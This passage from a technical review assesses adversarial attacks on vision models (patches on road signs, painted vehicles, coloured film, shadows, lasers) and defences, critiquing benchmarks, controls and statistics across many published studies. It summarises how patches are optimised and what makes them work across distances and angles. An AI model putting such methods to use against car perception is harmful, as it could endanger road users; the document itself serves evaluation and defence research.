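| Patch (inches) | Signs | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO | Faster R-CNN, trained | YOLOF, trained | DINO, trained |
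|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 × 10 | Drawn | 73.1% | 88.6% | 56.9% | 43.9% | 73.4% | 22.6% |
| 10 × 10 | Real | 39.2% | 38.9% | 28.0% | 5.1% | 12.7% | 0.1% |
| 10 × 20 | Drawn | 88.3% | 91.1% | 72.6% | 77.3% | 81.7% | 33.9% |
| 10 × 20 | Real | 56.1% | 52.8% | 38.4% | 23.5% | 34.7% | 0.1% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | Drawn | 99.6% | 100.0% | 96.4% | 98.8% | 98.9% | 52.7% |
| Two of 10 × 20 | Real | 82.0% | 86.1% | 83.5% | 53.6% | 64.3% | 4.3% |

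Tests on drawn signs overstate the danger in every case, by up to 61 percentage points. They also don't reliably show which detector is safer. With the smallest patch, YOLOF looks 15 points worse than Faster R-CNN on drawn signs, but the two perform equally on real ones. The team found no clear relationship between the two tests when it compared them for each type of sign, so an evaluator cannot apply a fixed correction to results on drawn signs.

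Much of the exaggeration comes from unrealistic lighting. A patch pasted at full contrast onto a shaded sign is far more vivid than a real sticker would be in the same place. When the team left out the relighting step, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Simplifying the geometry had a smaller effect.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches may be a smaller threat than people had believed. Their results support this for the smallest patch, but the pair of large patches still defeated all three ordinary detectors on more than 80 per cent of signs. One passage also understates the smallest patch's effect, giving the rise in missed signs on REAP-S as 8 to 12 points when the paper's table shows 23 to 32. On the full REAP benchmark, which has 100 types of sign, the smallest patch raised the share of missed signs by 11 to 18 points and the large pair by 46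 to 54. The attacker had only five photographs per type there, compared with 50 on REAP-S, which may explain part of the difference.

REAP has one photograph of each sign, so it cannot test a patch as a car approaches. It uses a single pair of lighting values per sign, which cannot reproduce glare or the edge of a shadow. The main results lack a plain sticker as a control, so they do not separate the effect of the pattern from the effect of covering part of the sign. The patch sizes are approximate because the team assumed one standard size for each type of sign. If the software treats a 24-inch stop sign as a 36-inch one, its 10-inch patch covers only as much of the sign as a real 6.7-inch patch would.

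### Adversarial training against patches

The software optimised new patches throughout training and added them to the training pictures to teach the detectors to find signs despite them. This cut the smallest patch's success rate on real signs to between 0.1 and 12.7 per cent, but the large pair still succeeded on more than half of the signs with two of the three detectors trained this way.

The third, DINO, did better on signs with the smallest patch than on clean signs, missing 1.8 per cent and 9.4 per cent respectively on the full benchmark. Hingun and colleagues suspect that it had overfitted to some of the training patches. It may, for instance, have learned to treat a patch as evidence of a sign. An evaluator could test this by putting patches on walls and lamp posts and counting false alarms.

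A patch built on the trained YOLOF succeeded against the trained Faster R-CNN 7.0 per cent of the time, compared with 5.1 per cent for a patch built on the trained Faster R-CNN itself. An attacker with full access to a detector should do at least as well as one without it, so the search had not found the best patch. Optimising a separate patch for every sign raised the success rate to 16.0 per cent. The team calls for more research before anyone fully trusts the apparent robustness of these detectors.

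### Eleven defences for detectors of people

Most other patch defences leave the detector unchanged and try to remove the patch before detection. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defences on composited photographs of people. They made 94 patches using 13 attacks and 11 detectors, and applied each patch to 1,000 images. Their main score is average precision (AP), which is high when a detector finds most of the people and ranks real people above false alarms.

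The table covers six of the nine uncertified defences. The scores on clean images come from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | How it finds the patch | Clean AP | Average AP under attack | Lowest AP under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 92.7 | 30.7 | – |
| NutNet | Looks for regions that a model of ordinary images cannot rebuild | 89.4 | 76.5 | 55.8 |
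| PAD | Looks for regions that do not fit their surroundings | 91.4 | 76.1 | 41.0 |
| NAPGuard | Uses a detector trained on patches | 92.7 | 75.9 | 46.9 |
| LGS | Looks for abrupt changes between pixels | 86.6 | 71.6 | 29.6 |
| SAC | Uses a network trained to outline patches | 92.7 | 60.9 | 20.6 |
| Zmask | Looks for regions that overexcite the network | 91.0 | 56.7 | 6.4 |

The three best defences restore almost three quarters of the AP lost to the patches. Their average scores are within a point of each other, but their lowest scores differ by up to 15 points, and the lowest score matters more when an attacker can choose the patch. PAD takes about 30 seconds per image, which makes it impractical for live video.

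These scores come from attacks that were not adapted to the defence. Zheng and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, which easily bypassed SAC but had little effect on PAD. This is weaker evidence for PAD than it sounds, because the attacker could not compute gradients through PAD's segmentation model and the team instead used an indirect method that kept the patch similar to its surroundings. That attack may have failed because the search method was poor, as with the gradient search over rotations in the previous section.

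How accurately a defence located patches also poorly predicted how well it stopped attacks. NAPGuard outlined patches most accurately, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet. A rough mask can be enough if it destroys the patch's pattern and leaves the person visible.

The team says that patches made to look natural, such as a picture of a dog, are especially hard to defend against. Most defences improved AP very little on these patches. But the undefended detectors already scored 71 to 73 against them, compared with 34 to 44 against three conventional attacks, so the defences had less lost AP to recover. With NutNet, AP was higher against both natural-looking patches than against any of the three conventional ones.

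Retraining three defences on the new collection of patches raised their AP by an average of 15.09 points. Over a fifth of that gain came from testing SAC against one patch design that the training had left out, where AP rose from 4 to 71. A defence trained on a narrow set of patches can evidently fail almost completely on a new design.

On the YOLOv3 detector, the two certified defences scored about 69 against a single patch, compared with 87 for NutNet. These scores come from one known attack, whereas a certificate covers every attack within its assumptions, so they do not show that NutNet is safer.

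In a small test with printed patches, PAD performed worse than several other defences because it mistook people for patches, a result that tests on composited images had not predicted.

### Simulated streets

A simulator lets the evaluator choose the weather and camera position, which are fixed in a photograph. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) applied patterns from 23 published attacks to virtual vehicles, people and traffic signs in CARLA, a driving simulator built on the Unreal game engine.

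For vehicles and people, the team rendered each pattern on three objects in three places, in ten weather conditions and from eight directions, two elevations and five distances, for a total of 7,200 images per pattern. The set-ups were the same for every pattern, so a difference in results can only come from the pattern. The team ran 48 detectors on 24 sets of vehicle and person images, once over all conditions and six more times in smaller tests that varied selected conditions. Tests on four sets of traffic-sign images brought the total to 8,256 evaluations.

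The main metric is recall, the share of real objects that the detector finds:

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

where TP counts the objects found and FN those missed. The attack success rate is then

ASR = 1 − recall under attack / recall on clean objects

Lian and colleagues prefer recall to average precision because a hiding attack is meant to make the detector miss objects, and one minus recall is the share of objects missed. They also repainted the vehicles with random noise as a control. The table compares this control with ACTIVE, the strongest attack they tested, which covers the whole surface of a vehicle with a pattern.

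| Detector | Recall, clean vehicle | Recall, random paint | Recall, ACTIVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 0.846 | 0.479 | 0.268 |
| DETR | 0.746 | 0.328 | 0.232 |
| ATSS | 0.973 | 0.808 | 0.518 |
| YOLOv8 | 0.975 | 0.919 | 0.903 |
| YOLOv5 | 0.975 | 0.979 | 0.967 |

By the formula, ACTIVE's success rate against Faster R-CNN is 68 per cent, but random paint alone reaches 43 per cent. Most of the apparent success therefore comes from unusual paint, whatever its pattern, as it did with the aerial decals of Shrestha and colleagues.

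The choice of metric also matters, because ACTIVE barely changes YOLOv5's recall but lowers its average precision from 0.886 to 0.744. Average precision also falls when false alarms outrank real vehicles, so the pattern may have lowered YOLOv5's confidence scores for vehicles it still detected. A product that discards low-confidence detections could then miss those vehicles.

Attacks on vehicles lowered a detector's average recall by up to half, while attacks on people lowered it by less than a fifth. Newer detectors, including the YOLO series, were generally the most robust. For ten of the attacks on people, the median success rate across the 48 detectors was between 0 and 7 per cent. Most of these ten use flat patches, which are not visible from behind the person. Attacks work better when they cover the whole figure. A clothing pattern called AdvTexture lowered one detector's score from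 87 to 74 when it covered the whole figure, but only to 81 when applied as a single patch.

Three attacks on traffic signs did little damage to detection. The most effective, from Eykholt and colleagues, lowered recall by only 1 to 7 points. But the tests used ready-made patterns that other researchers had built, mostly against other, often older, detectors. The results therefore show how well those patterns transfer to YOLOv8, not how much damage a pattern built for it would do. REAP's patches were built for the detectors they were tested on, and did far more damage to sign detection.

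Averages over all conditions can also hide weak spots. When only the camera's elevation varied, over 100 images, YOLOv5's recall with ACTIVE fell to 0.74, compared with 0.97 in the full benchmark. With rain, snow, fog, night and long distances removed, ACTIVE cut YOLOv7's score from 93 to 41, almost exactly as its inventors had reported. Over the full range of conditions, YOLOv7's average precision fell only from 0.906 to 0.762, so an attacker who can wait for a clear day would get closer to the larger drop.

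CARLA's streets are artificial, and the simulated patterns never go through a printer or a real camera. The team invites readers to tell its renderings from photographs, which is difficult, but a detector may still respond to the two differently. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (2025), which tests patches against robots controlled by vision-language models, gives two reasons why attacks work less well outside the simulator. Real footage contains more clutter, noise, motion blur and perspective distortion, and a real robot smooths its movements, which partly corrects bad decisions.

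Measuring the gap between simulated and physical success rates takes many physical trials. Shrestha and colleagues found a simulated success rate of 12.1 per cent for their decals, but had so few physical images that they could only show that the real rate was below 13.3 per cent. Twenty trials with no successes, for example, would fit a true rate of up to 14 per cent.

### One patch in a reconstructed place

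Reconstruction makes it possible to compare renderings and photographs of the same object from the same camera position. In *AdvScene*, Yuan and Zhang do this in four steps:

1. They photograph an unaltered object from many angles and build a 3D model by Gaussian splatting, which represents a scene as a cloud of soft-edged coloured blobs that software can draw from any viewpoint.
2. They choose one view, called the anchor view, and optimise a patch for it.
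3. They attach the patch to the object in the model.
4. They move a virtual camera around and run the classifier or detector on each rendered picture.

The third step is the hardest, because only the anchor view shows what the patched object should look like. Many arrangements of blobs would match that view, including a patch floating in front of the object. The software therefore fits a plane to the object's surface, places new blobs on it and limits how far they can drift. It also penalises changes in how the rest of the scene looks from other viewpoints.

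The result is an operational envelope, the set of viewing conditions in which the fixed patch succeeds:

E = {θ ∈ Θ : S(θ) = 1}

Here θ is one viewing condition (the camera's direction, its position relative to the object, and its zoom and framing), Θ is the full range tested, and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. In practice, Yuan and Zhang divide the range into groups, such as distances of 1 to 3 metres at angles below 15 degrees, and report the success rate in each.

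A distant or oblique sign can defeat a model without any patch, so they also report the attack gain for each group B:

AG(B) = ASR_adv(B) − ASR_benign(B)

where the second term is the failure rate for the unaltered object. This formula does not remove the effect of covering part of the object. Applied to the PADetBench figures, it gives ACTIVE a gain of 58 points against Faster R-CNN, but the gain over random paint is only 21. An evaluator who wants to know what the optimised pattern adds should use the altered control as the baseline.

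### How well the renderings matched printed patches

Yuan and Zhang printed the patches and attached them to seven real objects: three road signs, a laptop, a book, an envelope and a binder. They took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera position for each and rendered the model from that position. A vision transformer classified both the photographs and the renderings. As a baseline, they warped a flat copy of the patch to match each view and laid it over a rendering of the clean scene.

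Across all views, the targeted attack succeeded in 45.26 per cent of the photographs, 45.96 per cent of the *AdvScene* renderings and 51.72 per cent of the overlays. The table gives these rates by distance and viewing angle.

| Distance | Angle | Printed patch | AdvScene | Flat overlay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.57% | 58.55% | 50.02% |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.22% | 31.71% | 57.66% |
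| Under 1 m | Over 45° | 0.19% | 0.00% | 59.85% |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.71% | 63.74% | 44.47% |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 48.96% | 53.40% | 47.19% |
| 1–3 m | Over 45° | 66.89% | 61.63% | 55.60% |
| Over 3 m | Under 15° | 24.70% | 42.17% | 13.89% |
| Over 3 m | 15–45° | 20.24% | 34.79% | 8.33% |

The overlay greatly overestimates the patch's success in close, oblique views, where it predicts success about 60 per cent of the time but the printed patch almost never works. Yuan and Zhang explain that an overlay can show the patch as if it faced the camera, when a real one would look narrow and be partly hidden.

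They summarise the match between renderings and photographs as an "ASR consistency":

consistency = 1 − |ASR_rendered − ASR_physical|

This gives *AdvScene* 99.30 per cent and the overlay 93.54 per cent. The measure is forgiving, as the overlay scored this high despite being wrong by 60 points in one group. It overestimated success in two groups and underestimated it in the other six, so most of its errors cancelled out in the average.

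The same cancellation raises *AdvScene*'s agreement figure. If every row of the table counts equally, its average error is 6.3 points and the overlay's is 19.0. *AdvScene* is still clearly better, but its agreement is nearer 94 per cent than 99. Beyond 3 metres it overestimates the success rate by 15 to 17 points, while the overlay underestimates it by 11 to 12, so the overlay is more accurate at those distances. Yuan and Zhang suggest that small errors in the model or the camera position matter more there because the object occupies so few pixels.

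Even a perfect match in every row would not show that the patch succeeded in the same pictures. If the rendered outcomes were unrelated to the physical ones but both kinds of picture kept their overall success rates, the consistency would still be 99.30 per cent, although the outcomes would agree in only about half of the pairs. A better measure would be the share of pairs in which the attack succeeds in both pictures or fails in both, which can be calculated because every rendering has a matching photograph.

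In the photographs taken at angles beyond 45 degrees, the printed patches succeeded 0.19 per cent of the time from under a metre but 66.89 per cent of the time from 1 to 3 metres. Distance alone is unlikely to explain this difference. With only seven objects in the test, the two distance groups may contain different objects.

### What widens the envelope

Yuan and Zhang then rendered patches in 59 reconstructions of everyday objects and 28 driving scenes with traffic signs, varying nine camera settings one at a time. Success was usually highest near the anchor view and fell as the camera moved away. Rotating the camera about its own line of sight mattered least, because the patch stays the same size and shape in the picture. In the driving scenes the envelopes were lopsided, because a car passes a roadside sign on one side only. The two detectors, YOLOv8 and RT-DETR, had different envelopes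 for the same scenes, so a patch that fools both from one position may still be more dangerous to one of them.

They also varied the way they made the patch, using targeted attacks on the everyday objects:

- *Expectation over transformation* made by far the largest difference. Without it, the patch worked almost nowhere outside the anchor view. A mild version helped slightly and a strong one widened the envelope substantially, but going further brought no consistent gain.
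- *Geometric changes* accounted for most of that benefit. Training the patch only on blur, noise and compression, or only on reduced camera resolution, left the success rate near zero in most views.
- *Larger patches* succeeded more often but still failed at unfavourable distances and angles. Round and square patches had similar envelopes.
- *Printable colours and smoothness*, which many physical attacks also encourage, had little effect on where the patch worked.
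- *L2 regularisation*, a penalty on the size of the pixel changes, hardly mattered. The results were nearly the same with no penalty and with a strong one.

The L2 result fits the earlier argument that the norm of a change is a weak indicator of its danger. It does not mean that faint patches work outdoors, because the penalty discourages large changes without limiting their size. The optimiser can still produce a large change if that makes the attack effective enough.

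Yuan and Zhang also moved a patch made for one book to books in other scenes, where it produced the attacker's label hardly more often than no patch at all. An attacker who prepares a patch for one place may therefore succeed much more often than a benchmark that reuses patches across scenes would suggest.

The driving results need the most caution. A car's camera usually sees a road sign from well over 3 metres away, where the renderings overestimated success. The physical check also covered only targeted attacks on one classifier, while the driving tests used detectors and attacks that hide the sign. The shapes of these envelopes are probably more reliable than the exact rates. The reconstructed scenes are mostly static, and the tests leave out changing light, weather, motion blur and the gloss of a real print.

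## Experiments with printed objects and projected light

A physical experiment includes effects that a rendering leaves out, such as the gloss of a print and the shake of a moving camera. In the experiments below, researchers altered real objects, photographed or filmed them, and gave the pictures to models they had chosen themselves. These tests can prove that an attack works in the physical world, but most used so few objects and journeys that their percentages are much less precise than they look.

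### Photographed printouts

Kurakin and colleagues printed clean and adversarial ImageNet pictures on an office printer, photographed the pages roughly head-on with a phone, and used software to crop out each picture. They then ran the crops through Inception-v3, the classifier they had used to build the attacks.

They compared three attack methods. The fast method moves every pixel value by the full budget in one step. The basic iterative method takes many steps of one brightness level each. The least-likely-class method also takes small steps, but towards the label to which the model assigns the lowest probability. Each row of the table shows the classifier's accuracy on 102 randomly chosen pictures, minus a few for which cropping failed. As before, the destruction rate is the share of successful attacks that the process undid.

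| Method | Budget (out of 255) | Attacked files | Photos of attacked prints | Photos of clean prints | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 16 | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative | 16 | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class | 16 | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Fast | 2 | 35.3% | 54.5% | 65.7% | 61.1% |
| Basic iterative | 2 | 28.4% | 62.6% | 70.7% | 71.7% |
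| Least-likely class | 2 | 20.6% | 68.6% | 71.6% | 82.1% |

Printing and photographing the images reversed the order of the methods, so an evaluator relying on the digital results would have misidentified the most dangerous physical attack. At a budget of 16, the least-likely-class method was by far the strongest on files but the weakest on photographs. Its attack gain over clean prints was only 11 percentage points, compared with 24 for the basic iterative method and 43 for the fast method.

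The larger budget also helped every method survive. With about 100 pictures per row, each accuracy figure has a margin of error of up to 10 points, so the small gains at a budget of 2 could be due to chance.

In a second test, the team kept only pictures that the model had misclassified with at least 80 per cent confidence before printing. This helped the fast method, whose destruction rate at a budget of 16 fell to 5.1 per cent. The rate rose to 60.0 per cent for the basic iterative method and 87.5 per cent for the least-likely-class method. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the iterative methods reach high confidence only through especially delicate patterns. High confidence on a digital file therefore does not reliably predict that an attack will work on paper. When Xu and colleagues later repeated the set-up, they identified printer distortion as the main obstacle.

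### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt and colleagues wanted a pattern that would fit on a real road sign and work from many positions. Their method looks for the change δ that solves

minimise λ‖M·δ‖ₚ + NPS + E over xᵢ of J(f(xᵢ + Tᵢ(M·δ)), y*)

The mask M is 1 where the stickers will go and 0 elsewhere, so the pattern cannot spread into the background. The first term penalises large changes, and λ sets the penalty's strength. In the last term, J measures how far the classifier's output f is from the attacker's label y*, averaged over pictures xᵢ of the sign. Tᵢ tilts and scales the pattern to match each picture. Expectation over transformation (EOT) usually generates its views by computer, but this team also used real photographs taken from different distances and angles.

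NPS, the non-printability score, comes from the earlier work on spectacle frames by Sharif and colleagues:

NPS = Σ over colours p in the pattern of Π over printable colours q of |p − q|

For each colour in the pattern, the software multiplies together that colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce. An exact match makes the product zero, so printable colours add no penalty.

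The team attacked two small classifiers it had trained. LISA-CNN has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. It distinguishes 17 American signs and was 91 per cent accurate on its test set. GTSRB-CNN, trained on German signs with American stop signs added, was 95.7 per cent accurate.

In the stationary test, the team photographed each sign from 15 positions, at distances of 5 to 40 feet (1.5 to 12 metres) and angles of up to 60 degrees. An attack counted only if the classifier gave the altered sign the attacker's label and had classified the clean sign correctly from the same position. In the drive-by test, the team filmed the sign with a phone from a car moving at up to 20 miles an hour, starting about 250 feet (76 metres) away and continuing until the car had passed the sign. The team took every tenth frame and cropped it to the sign by hand.

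| Altered sign | Classifier | Stationary test | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign under a full-size poster | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 100% |
| Stop sign with abstract black and white stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 84.8% |
| Stop sign with graffiti-like stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | – |
| Right-turn sign with an altered arrow | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | – |
| Stop sign with abstract stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 87.5% |

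The paper gives the drive-by results without frame counts. A rate of 84.8 per cent requires at least 33 frames, with 28 successes, so the well-known figure may come from only a few dozen pictures taken on one or two short drives.

The team also tried Inception-v3, a much larger classifier. One sticker made it label a microwave oven as a phone in 9 of 10 photographs, and another made it label a coffee mug as a cash machine in 10 of 14. A large network therefore had the same weakness as the small ones, although these tests covered only two household objects at short range.

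### The dispute over distance and detectors

In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that such patterns would not matter to a car, because a moving camera sees a sign from many distances and angles. They printed 100 stop signs on A4 paper, each in a clean version and three attacked versions, and photographed them from two distances. At half a metre, the YOLO detector found 65 per cent of the clean signs and 29 per cent of those with the most effective pattern. At 1.5 metres, it found 28 per cent of the clean signs and 27 per cent of those with the pattern. They also drove towards printed signs, and YOLO misread an attacked one in only two frames. A car that took a majority vote over recent frames would ignore such a brief error.

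The comparison at 1.5 metres is weak evidence, because YOLO already missed 72 per cent of the clean signs there, leaving few detections for an attack to prevent. In another result from Lu and colleagues, the attack had a larger effect at the greater distance. For patterns built on a sign classifier with the fast method, the detection rate at half a metre was 47 per cent, compared with 67 for clean signs. At 1.5 metres it was 7 per cent, compared with 30. They attribute this to the coarser pattern, which stayed visible from further away. None of their three methods had optimised a pattern for more than one view, so the experiment showed that patterns optimised for one view work poorly from others, but not that all patterns do.

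Their second paper, in October, dealt directly with the road signs of Eykholt's team. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, ran YOLO and Faster R-CNN on that team's own pictures and videos. Both detectors found the altered signs about as well as real ones. The paper gives several reasons why a classifier is easier to fool:

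- Cropping a sign closely and resizing it removes most of the effect of distance and angle, so the classifier never had to cope with either.
- The classifiers saw the sign at only 32 by 32 pixels, where a few altered pixels can carry a lot of weight.
- A detector has to find the sign itself and never places its box exactly, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box.
- A detector also sees the surroundings, which help it to recognise the sign.

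Eykholt and colleagues later tested the first point by cropping at random. The abstract stickers produced the attacker's label 70 per cent of the time on LISA-CNN and 60 per cent on GTSRB-CNN. But the classifiers still gave a wrong label 90 and 100 per cent of the time, respectively, so careful cropping had mainly helped the attacker choose which wrong label they gave.

At the end of October, Athalye and colleagues responded to the argument about angles with 3D-printed objects. They made a turtle and a baseball with surface patterns generated by EOT, and photographed each 100 times while walking around it. The target was again a classifier, Inception-v3, which had correctly classified unaltered prints of both objects. It classified the patterned turtle as a rifle in 82 photographs and correctly in 2, and the patterned baseball as an espresso in 59 and correctly in 10. A pattern can evidently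 work across a wide range of angles. The experiment showed less about distance, because the patterns were optimised for camera distances between 2.5 and 3.0 units, a range of only 20 per cent, and a car approaching a sign covers a far wider range.

By December, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) had themselves fooled a detector, Faster R-CNN. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they optimised patterns over frames from 12 videos of stop signs. When software drew the three patterns into new footage, the detector missed nearly every sign. Once printed, two of the patterns had almost no effect, and only the third, by far the most garish, clearly worked. Its effect depended heavily on the background. Against trees, the detector found the altered sign in 13 of 77 frames and a clean sign in 71 of 77, an attack gain of 75 points. Against the sky, it found the altered sign in 65 of 132 frames and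 the clean one in 80 of 128, a gain of 13 points. These gains are probably too low, because the altered sign was 30 inches wide and the clean one 20, and larger signs are easier to detect.

Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, then applied EOT to Faster R-CNN. They altered only the red part of a stop sign, to keep the white lettering readable, and set it up in a car park beside a genuine sign. A car approached from about 200 feet (60 metres) at 5 to 15 miles an hour. They made three drives, each with a different pattern on the altered sign. The detector recognised the genuine sign in every frame, but it recognised the altered sign in only 1 of 405 frames, 0 of 445 and 0 of 367, so a majority vote across frames would not protect against these failures.

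Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues extended their method to YOLOv2 in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), then ran the same videos through Faster R-CNN to test whether the attack transferred. The table shows the share of frames in which the detector missed the stop sign.

| Detector | Altered sign | Indoors | Outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | Poster | 202 of 236 (86%) | 156 of 215 (73%) |
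| YOLOv2 | Two stickers | 210 of 247 (85%) | 146 of 230 (63%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Poster | 189 of 220 (86%) | 84 of 209 (40%) |
| Faster R-CNN | Two stickers | 146 of 248 (59%) | 47 of 249 (19%) |

Filming began only 30 feet (9 metres) from the sign, which a car at 30 miles an hour covers in 0.7 seconds. The videos therefore cannot show whether a car would have detected the sign earlier. The paper also gives no miss rate for a clean sign, so how much the attack raised that rate is unknown. Faster R-CNN had to be 80 per cent confident for a detection to count, whereas Chen and colleagues used a threshold of 30 per cent, which is harder for an attacker to defeat.

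By the end of 2018, Zhao and colleagues had reported attacks that worked from 1 to 25 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees to either side. The attacks succeeded over 72 per cent of the time from a car moving at 30 kilometres an hour.

These results refute the claim that changing distance and angle protect a detector from every printed pattern, but much of the objection still holds. Results on closely cropped signs are weak evidence about detectors, and the patterns that fooled detectors were large and conspicuous. Each pattern also failed from some positions. From 5 feet away at 60 degrees, Chen's detector recognised all three altered signs as stop signs. Knowledge of the model also mattered. When Chen and colleagues tested seven other detectors on photographs of the untargeted pattern from their 15 indoor positions, six found a stop sign in every photograph, and the seventh found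 one in 12 of them.

### Coloured film, shadows and lasers

An attack that uses light or a filter has far fewer settings to choose than one that uses a printed pattern. In *Adversarial Color Film*, Hu and Shi (2022) placed a tinted transparent film in front of the camera. Three colour values and one of four strengths define the film, which gives about 67 million combinations. They searched these with a genetic algorithm, which keeps the more successful candidates, recombines them and makes random changes. The search needed only the model's predicted label and confidence score.

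The search found a film that changed the label for 95.9 per cent of 1,000 ImageNet pictures that ResNet-50 had classified correctly. The team then printed films and photographed objects through them. The attack succeeded in 80.8 per cent of 26 indoor photographs and 86.7 per cent of 105 outdoor ones. The outdoor photographs showed only three objects: a black swan, a bin and a street sign.

These rates apply to an attacker who can fit a new film for each picture, because the search starts over each time and stops at the first film that works. Someone who tampers with a car's camera has to leave one film in place for everything the car passes. Hu and Shi's other study is closer to that case because it laid the same tint over every picture, and ResNet-50 was still right about half the time under even the worst tint. That study also suggests that a randomly chosen film would cause many of the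 errors, but the physical test did not include random films as a control. Some of the errors were also mild, such as calling a cliff an alp.

A shadow attack also has few settings. Zhong and colleagues introduced it in *Shadows can be Dangerous* (2022), using an algorithm to search for the shadow shape and position that most disrupt the classifier. *Time Traveling to Defend Against Adversarial Example Attacks in Image Classification* (2024) applied the attack to Street View photographs of real signs, again targeting LISA-CNN. Drawing a shadow into a photograph tests the classifier but leaves out the difficulty of maintaining a real shadow, which moves with the sun and fades under cloud.

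*Shadows Aren't So Dangerous After All* (2022) proposes a defence that gives the classifier a threshold map of the sign as an extra input, which typically marks whether each pixel is brighter or darker than its neighbours. A shadow darkens neighbouring pixels together, so it should change the map mainly along the shadow's edge.

Projectors and lasers leave no trace once someone switches them off. *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (2022) describes Short-Lived Adversarial Perturbations, a light-based attack on self-driving cars. For an earlier attack with a laser beam, Hu and Shi quote success rates of 100 per cent indoors and 77.4 per cent outdoors. They add that laser and projector attacks work only in weak light, so a success rate measured at dusk cannot be assumed to hold at noon.

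### Patches along the edge of a sign

Most sticker attacks cover the part of a sign that drivers read. In *The Outline of Deception* (December 2025), Ji, Hu and colleagues moved the pattern to the rim, leaving the number or arrow clear. Their software finds the sign's outline and generates a patch that follows its edge, penalising colours and textures that stand out from the background. They report success rates of up to 90 per cent against four sign-recognition networks and say printed versions kept working from different distances and angles.

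The design preserves the label well because it leaves alone the lettering that people seem to rely on most. But "up to 90 per cent" is the best of several results, and the targets were classifiers. Lu's objection to the first road-sign experiments therefore applies here too. A detector has to find the sign before anything can classify it, and the outline may matter more or less for detection than for classification.

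### Frames, controls and chosen conditions

Video makes a small experiment look large. In Chen's drives, the car moved less than a foot (30 centimetres) between one frame and the next, so neighbouring frames were almost the same picture. If a run has m frames and the outcomes of any two have a correlation of ρ, the run carries about as much information as

m / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent frames. For 405 frames, a correlation of 0.1 leaves the equivalent of about 10 frames, and a correlation of 0.5 leaves 2. The true correlation is unknown, but it is hardly zero when a detector misses a sign hundreds of times in succession.

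It is safest to count results by drive. The attack succeeded in all three of Chen and colleagues' drives. With 95 per cent confidence, that shows only that it would succeed in at least 37 per cent of similar drives, because 0.37 cubed is about 0.05. The side-by-side control makes it almost certain that the altered signs caused the failures in those three drives, but it is much less certain how often the attack would work on other days, roads and cameras.

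Lu's December experiment shows why a control is essential. In one set of distant frames against the sky, Faster R-CNN missed the altered sign in all 28 frames, but it also missed the clean sign in all 24 matching frames. Without the clean sign for comparison, the attack would have appeared to succeed every time.

A clean sign controls for distance and light, but not for the effect of covering part of the sign. Controlling for that requires an unoptimised sticker of the same size, in the same place and with similar colours. Neither Eykholt's road-sign tests nor Chen's included one. Chen and colleagues do show four ordinary photographs of stop signs with features such as graffiti, stickers or foreign lettering. Their detector recognised all four, three of them with 99 per cent confidence, which suggests that everyday clutter rarely hides a stop sign from it. But four hand-picked photographs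 are too few to establish this, and small classifiers such as LISA-CNN may be easier to disrupt. In the simulated tests of painted vehicles, random paint alone accounted for most of the apparent success. If a plain sticker works nearly as well as an optimised one, a vehicle's operator has a larger problem, because any vandal can cause the failure without a computer.

Nearly all these researchers tested their own attacks under conditions they chose. Chen's team adjusted the strength of each pattern by hand, chose target labels whose objects resemble a stop sign in size and shape, and tested only the stronger patterns outdoors. These choices are reasonable for proving that an attack is possible, but they make the success rate a best case.

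A sceptic's choices can distort the result in the other direction. Lu and colleagues, for example, acknowledged in their first paper that their attack on the detector was inefficient because it also targeted parts of the output unrelated to stop signs.

Independent tests are rarer and have usually found weaker effects. Lu's team could retest the first road signs because Eykholt's team shared its full-resolution videos. The pattern from Eykholt's team also had little effect in the simulated benchmark by Lian and colleagues. Both retests measure only how well the pattern transfers to other models.

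## Tests and field reports on commercial systems

After a car's network detects a traffic sign, other software determines how long to keep the detection, when to show it to the driver and whether to brake. An attack has model-level success if it fools the network on a frame, and system-level success if it changes what the product shows or does. The experiments with printed signs measured model-level success on networks the researchers had chosen. Few researchers have tested commercial products, where the attacker usually cannot inspect the network and the rest of the system may cancel the attack's effect.

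### Thirty combinations on four cars

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) ran the largest such test, reported in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*. They borrowed or rented four cars from the 2023 and 2024 model years. They list five candidates (Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson), but under an agreement with the makers they do not reveal which four they tested and call the cars C1 to C4.

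Wang's team chose three published hiding attacks that had already transferred between models on printed signs. Two were the attacks on detectors by Eykholt's and Zhao's teams. Jia and colleagues had published the third, FTE, in 2022 and tried it on a commercial car whose model they did not name. None of the code was public, so Wang's team rebuilt all three attacks and compared their success rates with the published ones. The rebuilt versions of Eykholt's attack and FTE came within three percentage points of the originals, while the rebuilt version of Zhao's attack reached 84.5 per cent, compared with 60.5 per cent for the original.

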